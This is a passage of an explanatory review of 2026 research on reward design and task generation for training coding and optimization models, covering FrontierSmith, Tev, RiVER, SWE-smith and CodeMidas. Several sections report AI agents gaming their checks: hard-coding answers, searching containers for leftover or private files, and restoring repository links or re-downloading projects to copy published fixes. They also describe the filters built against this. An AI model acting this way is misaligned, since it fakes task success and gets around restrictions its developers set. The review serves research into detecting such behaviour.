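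Dividing the second figure by the first gives the approximate quality of the valid answers alone. This was 49% before training and 50% after, compared with 84% for o3, so the model mostly learned to follow the rules rather than to optimize. On route planning, the share of valid answers rose from 3.5% to 98.2%, but their quality stayed at about 29% of the heuristic's. The exception was tasks that involve choosing a subset, such as knapsack packing, where quality rose from 57% to 84%.

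Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, used the same ten tasks and reported the same scores for the trained model, so the two papers amount to one experiment. The later paper adds a comparison with a pass-or-fail reward, which gave every valid answer the same amount. The model trained with that reward produced 86.6% valid answers, but its average quality ratio was only 17.8%, so its valid answers were about 21% as good as the heuristic's. Any order of the cities is a valid tour, so the model had no reason to look for a short one. The abstract reports that the graded reward improved solutions by 28.8%, but the gain is 28.8 percentage points, which makes the ratio about 2.6 times as high.

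This pass mark was very easy to reach. A stricter one, such as coming within 10% of the heuristic, would also have rewarded quality, but it would have produced many more empty groups early in training. The graded reward removes the need to choose a pass mark.

Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate good answers from a much larger model. Only 56.8% of the copy's answers were valid, but those were about 76% as good as the heuristic's. The 76% may be partly because the copy failed on the hardest instances, which then didn't count towards that figure. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning from a ratio had not taught the original model the strategies that the larger model already used.

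Graded training also helped slightly on other kinds of problem. The average score on five unrelated tests of maths, logic, knowledge and instruction following was 50.4 before training, 51.1 after pass-or-fail training and 53.6 after graded training. Li and colleagues credit the variety of tasks more than the amount of data. But with the total amount of training data fixed, the average was 53.0 with three tasks, 52.9 with five, 53.1 with seven and 53.6 with all ten. Three tasks produced most of the gain, and the rest is small enough to be chance.

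### Rewarding the improvement over a baseline

The task in Lv, Lu and colleagues' *AHD Agent* (2026) is closer to FrontierSmith's, because the model writes code. The model receives an optimization problem, usually with a starting heuristic, and has several turns to improve the heuristic. On each turn it can test a new version, examine the problem instances or check how much its code differs from earlier attempts.

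Only the final heuristic is rewarded, based on its improvement over a baseline heuristic on a set of instances. A response with no code gets −2, and code that crashes or breaks the rules gets −1.5. A heuristic that does worse than the baseline gets its own score instead of a flat zero, so a group of four poor heuristics can still be ranked.

Every rollout in a GRPO group has the same baseline, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so subtracting the baseline first doesn't change how the working heuristics compare with each other. It only changes how far their scores are from the fixed penalties. If the scores are raw route lengths, a working heuristic that makes routes more than 1.5 units longer would get a lower reward than one that crashes.

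Lv and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on two routing problems, each with two kinds of solver. On delivery routing with a simple solver, the model's heuristics gave routes 37.6% longer than the reference before training and 21.2% longer after. With a solver that imitates how ants find paths, the routes were 125.8% longer before training and 30.0% longer after. The trained model needed about 11 to 15 tests of its code per problem, while rival methods used 100 or more.

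The trained model also did well on some problems outside its training. When allowed 100 tests, it beat a specialist method on knapsack packing and on a routing problem in which the program chooses which places to visit. It did worse than the specialist method on packing items into bins. All these results compare a trained model with an untrained one or with other methods, so they show that a model can learn from a graded score, but not that a graded score works better than pass or fail.

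A reward at the end of a long attempt also has the weakness of crediting every turn equally, whether the turn produced the improvement or wasted time.

### Tev builds the answer first

Hu and colleagues built Tev to give credit for progress during long computer tasks. These tasks are closed-ended, but few attempts finish them, so the main obstacle is groups of attempts in which none succeeds.

Most automatic pipelines have a language model write a task, then its files, then its verifier, and the three can describe slightly different problems. Tev instead starts with the answer. For each family of tasks, coding agents write a generator program, which the researchers review. Given a random seed and a size, the generator creates a complete and correct state, such as all the customers, products and transactions of a shop. It also selects which records it will later damage and how.

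The generator then lists the stages of the work and how they depend on each other. It writes the correct state out as ordinary files, such as spreadsheets and databases, and checks that it can recover the state from them exactly. Then it applies the planned damage, such as duplicating or deleting records or scrambling labels. The agent gets the damaged files and a description of the required output. Because the generator has a record of the damage, nobody has to solve the task to find the correct answer.

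In one example, an agent must rebuild a fictional company's accounts. The company holds $246 million in cash. Its annual filing lists 239, a later correction 243, and the latest entry in a separate data feed 246. A policy document gives the feed priority. The wrong figures also don't add up, so a careful agent can check its choice.

Once a generator exists, making a task takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time and doesn't require a language model. The full collection has 1,170 tasks in seven areas, including data engineering, security and mathematics.

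### Credit for part of the work

The hidden state also lets Tev score unfinished work. Each task has a median of eight checkpoints, and a scoring program compares the agent's files with the correct state at each one. If checkpoint $v$ has weight $w_v$, the progress score of the files $s$ is

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_v w_v\, \tilde{c}_v(s)$$

where the weights add up to 1. The credit $\tilde{c}_v(s)$ is the lowest partial score among the checkpoint and everything it depends on. If an agent's sales table is 40% correct, the totals calculated from it can earn at most 0.4, even if they happen to be right.

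The reward for a rollout is 1 if the submitted work passes every check, plus 0.25 times the final progress score. A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25. Each turn gets credit for the progress made from that point on, compared with other rollouts at the same turn. Deleting correct work reduces credit. Crediting turns this way avoids reinforcing wasted turns as strongly as useful ones.

Hu and colleagues tested how often a graded score distinguishes between attempts that all fail. They ran 24 groups of eight rollouts on the task of building a shop's database from six months of messy records. All 192 rollouts failed, so pass or fail would have taught the model nothing, but the progress scores differed within every group. In one group, two agents submitted incomplete databases, five reached their text limit, and one built a complete database but never submitted it.

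The extra credit can give a higher average reward to a model that passes less often. Suppose one model passes 10% of the time and almost completes the task when it fails. Its average reward is 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.35. Another model passes 25% of the time but makes no progress when it fails, and averages 0.31. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only when the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

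They also knew of Wang's result, and argue that Tev is safe because its credit measures exact progress towards the correct state. Their training method is a further safeguard because it subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the spread, so partial credit stays small next to the reward for a pass.

### Fourteen ways to cheat

A task enters the collection only if it passes eight automatic checks. One of them runs 14 cheating strategies, including submitting nothing, copying the input, hard-coding the answer to one version and looking for private files. Every strategy must score zero on both the final check and the progress score. This matters as much for the progress score as for the final check, because when every attempt in a group fails the final check, the progress score is the only reward.

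Other checks test whether the task makes sense. Two separately written solvers must produce identical outputs, since a disagreement would mean the instructions are ambiguous. The progress score must rise to 1 as the reference solution proceeds and fall when someone damages finished work. The solvers, the final check and the progress scorer must not share code, so that a bug in one doesn't carry over to the others.

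Fourteen fixed strategies are easier to run than Xiaomi's agent that searches for new exploits, but they can't catch an exploit nobody has thought of. However, comparing files with a known correct state leaves less room for exploits than checking a few properties of the output.

### What training on Tev achieved

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on the full collection. The table gives the share of attempts that solved a task completely. The first row is the computing and maths part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The other rows are versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The rows for versions 3.0 and 4.0 cover only tasks related to computing and maths.

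| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 18 | 12% | 16% | 29% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 22 | 9% | 14% | 53% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 18 | 4% | 10% | 52% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 76.4% | 79.4% | 87.4% |

With five attempts per task, the trained model, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each solved five of 18 tasks (28%) on Agents' Last Exam. The untrained model solved three, and the two additional tasks the trained model solved were both in maths and science.

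The training tasks also resemble that test. Hu and colleagues designed their generators around its seven subject areas. Both the test and the training examples include cleaning up a shop's database and cutting a cloud computing bill. They found no run of eight words that appears in both sets, which rules out copying but not practice on the same kind of job. The Terminal-Bench gains are better evidence of general improvement, but they are real but small and leave scores far below those of the best models.

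They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same tasks with and without partial credit, which reduced computing time more clearly than it improved skill. The model's average score on Agents' Last Exam was 0.25 before training, 0.25 after pass-or-fail training and 0.29 with partial credit. Given five attempts per task, it solved one task before training, one after pass-or-fail training and two with partial credit. Each training step took 9.0 GPU-hours with partial credit and 16.7 with pass-or-fail scoring, probably because the system discards empty groups and has to run new ones.

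Tev's partial credit measures how much of a known answer an agent has produced, so two agents that both finish get the same reward. Once the model reliably solves a task, it again has no differences within a group to learn from, this time because every attempt passes. On the polyomino packing problem, by contrast, four finished programs can still have four different densities, and the model keeps learning from them. Tev also uses the hidden answer to check its scorer thoroughly, and an open-ended problem doesn't have one. Hu and colleagues excluded open-ended "improve this" tasks when they chose their sources.

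### Scores from a language model

Many tasks have no known answer and no quantity that a program can measure. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to build interactive web apps from short requests. A language model scored the apps against a rubric, which is a list of requirements such as a button opening a panel when clicked. Before training, another model expanded each request to state everything the rubric would check. This guards against ambiguous rules like the one in "Yae Village".

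An app with an invalid format or broken code gets 0, and one that would fail when run gets 0.1. Any other app gets between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many requirements it breaks and how serious they are. The judge infers the app's behavior from its source code.

Jin and colleagues started with a model that passed 26.85% of the tasks on a benchmark of web apps, and trained it further in several ways. Rewarding only apps that met every requirement raised the pass rate to just 27.00%, while the graded reward raised it to 33.00%.

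Using the judge's explanations helped even more. The judge points to the code that probably caused each fault, and training penalizes that code more heavily in apps that did worse than their group's average. In apps that did better than average, training reinforces the faulty code by the normal amount and the rest slightly more. This raised the pass rate to 41.25%. Penalizing faulty code in every app gave only 37.00%, probably because an app can have faults and still be the best in its group.

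This method would be harder to apply to optimization problems. A button that does nothing usually has a faulty line of code behind it, but a program that produces a packing with a density of 47% may have no faults and still take a poor basic approach.

When a judge scores an app against a rubric, the reward has a maximum, even though building an app is open-ended. Two apps that meet every requirement get the same score, no matter how much better one of them is.

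The scores may also vary by chance. Suppose four apps are equally good and the judge gives them 0.70, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.70. Under GRPO, the second gets an advantage of +1.41 and the third gets −1.41, so the model gets a full-sized update from noise. A deterministic verifier would give four identical programs the same score, so their advantages would be zero. This is a good reason for FrontierCS to forbid language models as judges.

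Developers could run the judge several times and average the scores to reduce random errors. Averaging wouldn't remove a consistent bias, such as one toward long code or confident comments, and consistent errors are more harmful than random ones, as with faulty tests.

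## Does training on the mutated problems work?

He and colleagues trained two openly available models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, on 200 generated problems, and both became much better at open-ended coding. On FrontierCS, which is scored out of 100, the smaller model rose from 1.80 to 10.62 and the larger one from 7.70 to 19.82. To find out how much of the improvement came from the generated problems, the team also trained copies on human-made open-ended problems, on closed-ended problems and with random rewards.

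### The runs

Every copy trained with GRPO for 100 steps, in groups of eight rollouts. The model could not run or correct a program before the verifier scored it. Responses could be up to 16,000 tokens for the smaller model and 32,000 for the larger one.

This is very little training. He and colleagues report a batch size of eight. If that means eight problems per step, a whole run had 6,400 rollouts, and each of the 200 generated problems was used four times. Xiaomi's model produces about four times that many rollouts in a single step.

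The copies trained on human-made problems used either the 172 algorithmic problems in FrontierCS or all 40 ALE-Bench tasks. The closed-ended set had 200 contest problems from HardTests, which also supplied the seeds, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. In the random-reward run, the model trained on the FrontierCS problems but received a random reward between 0 and 100.

For the tests, each model attempted all 172 FrontierCS problems and ten of the ALE-Bench tasks five times. The table gives the average score, with the best-of-five score in brackets. An asterisk marks a score on problems that the model had trained on. He and colleagues left out two runs for the larger model because of the cost.

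| Practice problems | 9B, FrontierCS | 9B, ALE-Bench | 27B, FrontierCS | 27B, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1.80 (5.00) | 327 (327) | 7.70 (13.91) | 353 (498) |
| 200 generated | 10.62 (15.73) | 634 (782) | 19.82 (29.38) | 662 (938) |
| 172 from FrontierCS | 11.17 (16.29)* | 558 (762) | 13.98 (21.92)* | 544 (844) |
| 40 from ALE-Bench | 10.64 (15.70) | 657 (750)* | not run | not run |
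| 200 from HardTests | 5.38 (11.19) | 397 (513) | 11.20 (18.37) | 529 (923) |
| 172 from FrontierCS, random rewards | 3.04 (6.93)* | 377 (467) | not run | not run |

On the leaderboard that Mang and colleagues published in January 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 19.32 on the 172 problems and Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 34.58. The larger Qwen model therefore caught up with Gemini 2.5 Pro on an average attempt, but it was still behind on the best of five, with 29.38 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36.65.

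### Generated against human-made problems

For the smaller model, training on any of the three open-ended sets worked about equally well on FrontierCS. The gap between 10.62 and 11.17 is about 95 points in total across 172 problems, so solving one more problem almost perfectly on every attempt would close it. On ALE-Bench, training on the generated problems gave a rating 75 points higher than training on the FrontierCS problems and 24 points lower than training on the ALE-Bench tasks themselves.

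The copies trained on human-made problems had an advantage, because each took one test made up of problems it had practised on. The advantage was probably small, since each FrontierCS problem would have come up only four or five times in 100 steps, leaving little opportunity to memorize good answers. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that some FrontierCS problems are adaptations of ALE-Bench tasks, so practice on either human-made set may also have helped a little on the other.

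The larger model scored higher when trained on the generated problems, with 19.82 against 13.98 on FrontierCS and 662 against 544 on ALE-Bench. This is a strong result because the comparison model was tested on the same problems it had trained on. He and colleagues conclude that automatic generation can largely replace expensive work by experts, and that the method works better with a more capable model.

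The larger model gained 12.12 points from the generated problems, about twice the 6.28 it gained from the FrontierCS problems. The smaller model gained slightly more from the FrontierCS problems (9.37) than from the generated ones (8.82). It's hard to say why the larger model benefited so much more from the generated problems. The difficulty of the FrontierCS problems, which experts picked because the best models did badly on them, doesn't easily explain the difference, since it should have affected the smaller model more. A single unlucky run with the larger model would explain it, and He and colleagues report only one result for each combination of model and training set.

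The smaller model also scored about the same on FrontierCS after training on 40 human-made tasks as on 200 generated ones (10.64 against 10.62). The number of different problems may hardly matter in a run this short, so the experiment is a poor test of the main advantage of automatic generation, which is that a developer can make as many problems as the training needs.

GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the problems, and the much weaker Qwen models trained on them, so the experiment shows that strong models can write useful practice for weaker ones. In their slides, *Synthesizing Open-ended Problems at Scale*, Mang, He and colleagues describe the method as a kind of self-play, in which language models improve themselves by writing their own tasks, but the Qwen models didn't write theirs. A leading developer would want to know whether a model can learn from problems written by a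 model no better than itself, and nobody has tried that with FrontierSmith.

### Generated against closed-ended problems

The smaller model scored only 5.38 on FrontierCS after training on HardTests, compared with 10.62 after training on mutated problems that passed both filters. It scored 8.57 when trained on mutated problems without either filter, so mutation accounts for 3.19 points of the difference and filtering for the other 2.05. On ALE-Bench, mutation accounts for 167 points of the 236-point difference.

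He and colleagues take this as evidence that mutating closed-ended problems makes them better training material. That is probably right, but the HardTests run also differed from the others in its rewards. It used pass-or-fail rewards, so GRPO could learn nothing from a group of attempts that all failed, while the mutated problems had graded scores. Part of the 3.19 points may therefore come from the scoring rather than the new goals and rules.

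The HardTests sample may also have been unusually difficult. He and colleagues write that they drew the 200 problems at random from all 47,136, but the instructions published with their code first split HardTests by difficulty and then draw 200 problems into a file with "hard" in its name. The script that prepares the HardTests training data also refers to the hard sample. The team may have first made this list for its measurements of idea divergence, which also needed hard contest problems. Still, the most natural reading of the code is that the model practised on the hard problems. If so, it had fewer chances to earn any reward than with a typical mix, and the comparison makes closed-ended practice look worse than it is.

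Two more runs would separate the effects. One would train on ordinary contest problems but reward each program for the share of tests it passes. The other would train on mutated problems with a pass-or-fail reward, such as 1 for beating the baseline solution and 0 otherwise. If the first run did nearly as well as FrontierSmith, a developer could skip the mutation and just change the reward. Using the seeds of the 200 generated problems as the closed-ended set would also help, since each generated problem would then be paired with the problem it was mutated from.

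For the larger model, the closed-ended problems worked better than He and colleagues' discussion suggests. It scored 529 on ALE-Bench after training on HardTests, close to the 544 it scored after training on FrontierCS. On the best of five attempts, the HardTests copy scored 923, ahead of the FrontierCS copy (844) and just behind the copy trained on generated problems (938). For a user who can run five programs and keep the best one, the generated problems offered almost no advantage over ordinary contest problems on that benchmark. On an average attempt, their advantage was 133 points.

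### Random rewards and the best of ten checkpoints

The random-reward run checks whether the training procedure improves the model without useful feedback. The smaller model's score rose from 1.80 to 3.04 on FrontierCS and from 327 to 377 on ALE-Bench, or from 327 to 467 on the best of five ALE-Bench attempts. These gains are unexpected because random rewards push the model in random directions, which shouldn't improve its skill.

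Some of this rise probably comes from how He and colleagues picked the scores to report. They saved ten versions of the model, or checkpoints, during training, and for each column of the table they reported the one that scored best on the test problems. The untrained model had only one version to test. If ten checkpoints are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of one point, the best of the ten will on average look about 1.5 points better than it is. The usual way to avoid this is to pick the checkpoint on one set of problems and report its score on another.

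The best checkpoint can differ between columns, so the four numbers in a row may come from four different versions of the model. A developer who had to release one version would probably get slightly lower scores on at least some of the tests.

A rough correction is to measure gains from the random-reward run's scores instead of the untrained model's. By that measure, the generated problems improved the smaller model by 7.58 points on FrontierCS and 257 on ALE-Bench, compared with reported gains of 8.82 and 306. Most of the reported gain therefore remains. The model trained on HardTests scored 397 on ALE-Bench, only 20 points above the random-reward run, which leaves little of its gain. The larger model has no random-reward run, so the same correction isn't possible there.

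Choosing checkpoints this way affects comparisons between trained models less, because each copy's checkpoint was chosen from ten. He and colleagues also plotted the smaller model's scores throughout training. The copy trained on filtered problems stayed ahead of the unfiltered and HardTests copies, so a single lucky checkpoint is unlikely to explain their ranking.

Small differences in the results are less reliable. With only ten ALE-Bench tasks, a change of 240 rating points on one of them would erase the 24-point gap between the generated problems and the ALE-Bench tasks. Making five attempts per problem reduces the luck in a model's answers, but it doesn't show how the results would change if the team trained a second copy on the same problems. Zhang's experiment on weak tests dealt with this by repeating the training with five random seeds. Without repeats, the generated problems' 5.84-point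 lead over FrontierCS on the larger model is hard to interpret. That lead is large for this experiment, unlike the 0.55-point deficit on the smaller model.

### How much of the gain is learning to finish?

On ALE-Bench, the untrained 9B model's average over five attempts and its best of five are both 327.22. This can happen only if all five attempts on each task earned the same rating, or if the team tested the model once and filled in both columns with the result. If there were five attempts, the most likely explanation is that no program worked and that a failed submission gets a rating of about 327.

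A model that almost never produces a working program can improve a great deal without learning anything about optimization. For example, it may reason for so long that it reaches the 16,000-token limit before writing any code. Any practice set that rewards valid programs would teach it to write at least a crude solution, which would be a large improvement.

This would explain why the three open-ended sets gave the smaller model nearly the same FrontierCS score, although their problems differ a lot. It would also explain why random rewards, which don't favour finished programs, did little, and why practice on HardTests, where a valid but wrong program earned nothing, did less than practice on the open-ended sets. The larger model had twice as many tokens and started from a higher score, which would explain why its results differed clearly between practice sets.

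In Li and colleagues' work on ten NP-hard tasks, the trained model learned to give valid answers much more often, but its valid answers hardly improved. The same may be true of FrontierSmith, though this is still a guess. The team could test it by counting the valid attempts before and after training and comparing their scores. Higher scores among the valid attempts would show that the model had also learned to optimize.

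The generated problems follow the FrontierCS format and run in the same testing system. He and colleagues argue that the random-reward run rules out the possibility that the model improved just by seeing problems in that format. The run does show that exposure alone isn't enough. But a model can also learn a format from useful rewards, because a program that misreads its input scores zero, and random rewards can't teach that. The published code appears to convert the HardTests problems to the FrontierCS format too, so learning the format can't be the whole reason for the difference between the HardTests run and the run on generated problems.

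### Better scores and better ideas

Open-ended practice is meant to teach models to come up with different approaches and choose among them. The experiment measures only scores, which can rise because of a better idea, but also because of better tuning or fewer crashes.

Mang and colleagues ran into this in *FrontierCS 2*. One of its tasks concerns private lookups, in which a server returns a database entry without learning which entry the client wanted. In the published system, every reply carries a long list of correction values, but the client needs only one. The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the list with two checksums, similar to those that let a set of disks recover after two fail. This made each lookup much smaller than any other successful agent's. GPT-6.1 Sol reduced lookup size far less but got a slightly higher final score. The team found the checksum idea only by reading the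 code.

A similar analysis would be easy to do for the Qwen models. A judge could sort their FrontierCS programs by core strategy, as FrontierSmith already does when it filters problems, and count the strategies before and after training. A model that had learned to explore should use more strategies or choose the right one more often. Training could also narrow the range, because GRPO reinforces whatever scored best in the last round.

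### The agent study

On 40 tasks, He and colleagues ran Anthropic's coding agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.6. Unlike the Qwen models in training, these agents could run their programs and revise them.

On ALE-Bench, every agent averaged more than 100 turns and 3 million tokens. On the generated problems, the Claude agent used 6.3 million tokens over 113 turns. An agent rereads its whole history at every turn, so if each turn adds about 1,000 tokens, the agent reads about 6.4 million tokens over 113 turns, of which only about 113,000 are new.

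He and colleagues write in their abstract that agents take more turns and use more tokens on the generated problems, as they do on human-curated ones. The similarity holds for ALE-Bench but not for FrontierCS, where the sessions were short. FrontierCS would be the closer comparison, because the generated problems copy its format. Mang and colleagues make the claim more broadly in their slides, under the heading "Synthetic Tasks Match Human-curated Ones".

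Sessions may also run long because the agent keeps finding improvements or because it is stuck on a confusing statement. The filter on the generated problems may contribute too, since it was based on Sonnet 4.6's solutions and the agent with the 113 turns runs on that model. The study would be more informative if it reported how much the score improved between, say, turn 20 and turn 113, because if the score barely moved, the extra turns were wasted.

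In their blog post, He and colleagues present the generated problems as training material for long-running agents. The training experiment doesn't test this, because both Qwen models could give only one answer per attempt. He and colleagues list multi-turn training as future work and say they stopped at 100 steps because of their computing budget. Training agents to tune code for a graphics chip or improve a large existing codebase would also require generating the surrounding software, which FrontierSmith doesn't do.

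### What outsiders can check

He and colleagues published the code for training and testing the models, but only ten of the 200 generated problems and not the system that made them. Other groups can therefore repeat the HardTests and random-reward runs, but not the most important run, which used the 200 generated problems.

The repository describes the script for the generated problems as "9B + synthetic mix", which could mean a mixture of generated problems or a mixture of generated and other problems. If the mix included FrontierCS problems, the gain could not be credited to the generated problems alone. He and colleagues write that this run used 200 generated problems, so the label is probably just imprecise. A list of the problems, like the one they published for HardTests, would settle the question.

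FrontierCS scores are also hard to check independently because Mang and colleagues release only some of the benchmark's test cases and ask others to send in their solutions for an official score. The same people lead both projects, with Qiuyang Mang as first author of the benchmark's paper and one of two lead authors of FrontierSmith's. The ten released problems have numbers in the benchmark's repository. The team therefore knew the FrontierCS problems well when it designed FrontierSmith and could have unintentionally made choices that suited those problems, though none of this suggests cheating. The ALE-Bench results are more valuable because Sakana AI and AtCoder built that benchmark, although ten tasks is a small test.

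The agent study is the easiest part to repeat. The repository lists 30 problems, ten each from HardTests, FrontierCS and the generated set, and includes instructions for running an agent on the ten generated ones.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of FrontierSmith by December 2026. The only later paper known to cite it is FrontierCS 2, which shares several of its authors and lists it among other ways of building tasks. In FrontierCS 2, Mang and colleagues made their new tasks by deleting code from published systems instead of mutating problems, because they wanted a test in which human experts had already set the standard, which a mutated problem lacks.

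### Evidence from other teams

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, tested the narrower question of whether training on problems with no known best answer improves a model. They trained Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, both about the same size as the smaller Qwen3.5 model, on 12 tasks from AtCoder's heuristic contests. People wrote all 12 tasks, so the experiment doesn't test mutation.

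The team found that raw scores make poor rewards. Tests with larger scores can dominate the average. Suppose program A scores 5,000 on one test and 20 on another, while program B scores 4,800 and 60. A has the higher average, 2,510 against 2,430, although it scores only 4% higher on the first test and B scores three times as high on the second.

A common mediocre solution can also receive more reinforcement than a rare good one. Suppose that in a group of eight programs, one scores 1.0, four slight variations on a standard heuristic score 0.8 each, and three crash and score 0. Under GRPO, the best program gets an advantage of +1.15 and each variation gets +0.67. Together the four variations get +2.67, so training pushes the model more towards the standard heuristic than towards the better program.

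Lin and colleagues' method, RiVER, ranks the programs separately on each test, so the size of the scores no longer matters. The best program gets a reward well above the rest, and the other valid programs get a smaller one. Tied programs each get the average of the ranks they occupy. For example, three copies tied for first each get rank 2, so the model can't get full credit by repeating itself.

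After training, the two models moved up 8.9% and 9.4% in ALE-Bench's ranking by rating. They also improved on pass-or-fail coding problems from LiveCodeBench and the USA Computing Olympiad, by averages of 2.4 and 3.5 percentage points. Models trained on the raw scores improved on ALE-Bench too, but not on the pass-or-fail problems.

In the FrontierSmith experiment, He and colleagues tested their models only on open-ended problems, so we don't know whether the models also got better, or worse, at ordinary programming. Anyone training a general coding model would need to know this, and Lin and colleagues' results make either outcome plausible. FrontierSmith's formula compares each program with a baseline, which puts different tests on a similar scale and avoids much of the trouble with raw numbers. But it doesn't stop four copies of a mediocre heuristic from outweighing one good program.

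Ranking would also make FrontierSmith's choice of baseline matter less, because the order of two programs stays the same whichever baseline the verifier uses, as long as both beat it. But ranks don't reflect the size of an improvement, so a trivial difference or random variation can determine which program wins. They also can't separate programs that have all reached a score cap, as in "Concat Factory".

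A third team, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), used imitation instead of rewards. In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, they collected 156,000 records of automated searches for better solutions to 371 optimization tasks in ten fields. They trained models with 2 to 9 billion weights to reproduce these records, then tested them on 22 tasks kept out of training. The trained models did 10.22% better on average than models without this training. With further reinforcement learning on the test task itself, one model matched the best known results on two circle-packing problems.

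The results on held-out tasks are useful evidence for FrontierSmith, which also depends on skill at one set of optimization problems transferring to another. But Lee and colleagues needed a record of someone searching for solutions to each problem before a model could learn from it. Reinforcement learning needs only the generated problem and its verifier, provided the model can already write a program that earns some reward.

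## How are software and terminal tasks generated, and do they train as well as human-made ones?

FrontierSmith's problems fit on a page, and each solution is a single program. Programmers spend much of their time changing existing software, often with thousands of files and many outside libraries, or typing commands into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. Developers generate far more training tasks for both kinds of work than FrontierSmith's 200. Nearly all of these tasks are closed-ended. The agent has to fix a bug, add a feature or set up a server, and tests check whether it succeeded.

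The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from methods that build on existing tasks, to methods that draw on real software, to methods that generate everything from scratch. Methods that use less human-made material can produce more kinds of task, but there is less to check their results against.

### Breaking code that works

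The first large collections of software tasks came from repositories, which store a project's code and its change history. When one person reports a bug (an issue) and another proposes a fix (a pull request) with new tests, researchers can rebuild the project as it was before the fix and ask an agent to fix the bug. But few pull requests have both a clear issue and useful tests, and each task may need a different old version of the project and its libraries.

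*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) installs the current version of a project once and then puts many bugs into it. An agent gets up to 100 steps to install a popular Python project and run its tests. A person then checks the installation, and the project stays in the collection if more than 80% of its tests pass.

The bugs come from several sources. A language model can add a bug to a function, or rewrite the function from only its name and description, which often produces a bug by accident. A script that uses no model can delete a loop or swap one operator for another. The system can also combine several small bugs, or have a model undo a pull request that the project's developers accepted.

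The system applies each candidate bug, runs the project's tests, and keeps the bug only if a test that used to pass now fails. It keeps about half the candidates. A language model then reads the bug, one of the failing tests and the error output, and writes an issue like the ones users post. For example, suppose a function gives a discount on orders of at least $100, and the script changes "at least" to "more than". The test for an order of exactly $100 fails, and the issue describes a customer who should have received the discount.

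Because the original code still exists, each task is known to have a solution and comes with tests that can check for it. Yang and colleagues made 50,137 tasks from 128 projects this way, with a median change of five lines. To check whether the tasks were realistic, they trained a model on 1,699 human difficulty ratings and used it to rate the collection. The average difficulty for each kind of bug ranged from 5.27 to 5.72 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 5.01 for SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real issues.

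CLI-Gym creates about 1,700 terminal tasks by breaking the setup of a working computer instead of breaking a function. The agent has to repair the setup from the command line. A missing library or a wrong setting would be enough to make a task.

### Writing the request after the change

R2E-Gym, which Jain and colleagues built in 2025, makes tasks from commits, the recorded changes to a project's code. Many commits have no issue attached and only a brief message, so they don't state a task. A language model therefore reads the change and writes a request that could have led to it, which researchers call backtranslation. The code before the commit is the starting point, and the code after it is the reference solution. The tests come from the project, or a model generates them.

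Here people wrote the code change and a model wrote the description, so the method preserves the variety of real changes better than a script that swaps operators. But because the model has seen the answer, it may leave out details that the tests depend on. If the commit names a new function "load_rows" and a test calls it by that name, the request has to mention the name, or an agent with a good solution will fail.

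### Removing a feature

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project at Xiaomi, generates tasks from source code alone, without issues, commits or existing tests. An agent reads a codebase and picks a feature users can reach from outside, such as a command or a library function. It deletes the main code for that feature, tidies the rest so the project still makes sense, and writes a description of what the feature should do.

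The agent then builds the tests by running the original code on many inputs and recording what happens. Another review checks every test and removes any requirement that isn't in the description. For example, if the description specifies a type of error for a missing file, the test checks only the error's type, not the wording of its message.

The system then runs each task in six fresh containers, which are packaged copies of a machine that start in the same state. The tests must fail in the two that lack the feature and pass in the four that have it. One agent searches the container for leftover copies of the deleted code, since an agent in training could paste them back in. A reviewer then compares four attempts with the test results, as in the audit for MiMo-V2.6. Finally, a leading model attempts each task several times, and Ye and colleagues keep only tasks with at least one success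 and one failure.

The resulting set has 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. The median reference solution changes 142 lines, compared with five in SWE-smith, and about two thirds of the solutions change more than one file. Reflection AI uses a similar method to train its Beam model and says it adds larger changes, across several parts of a program, to the tasks it takes from repositories.

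All the methods so far use public code, so an agent may look for the published answer, as Xiaomi's model did. Alibaba's Qwen team reports the same problem in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The team had removed each training repository's link to its online copy, but agents restored the link or downloaded the project again to find the fix. The team now blocks any command that contains both a repository's address and a download tool.

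### Writing everything from scratch

In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) have a language model propose whole software projects in a system called SWE-Playground. Because the projects are new, they have no published solutions. The prompt requires several interacting parts and demanding algorithms, and forbids libraries that would do the main work. The model divides each project into phases, then modules, then tasks about the size of one pull request, each with a checklist of things to test.

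An agent then sets up empty files and functions, and a second agent writes the tests from the checklist. Once the tests exist, an agent writes the code one task at a time, so that later tests can build on finished parts. The tests are so strict that even good solutions would often fail on details if the agent couldn't read them, so it is allowed to. Before scoring, the system restores the original tests in case the agent edited them.

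A finished project can provide several kinds of task. The system can insert a bug and ask the agent to repair it or to write a test that exposes it. It can also empty every function and ask the agent to rebuild the project. Zhu and colleagues collected 704 solutions from 28 projects.

With no original code, the tests and the solution can be checked only against each other. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but if both agents misread the specification in the same way, the tests still pass. FrontierSmith has the same weakness when one model writes the test inputs, the scorer and the sample solutions.

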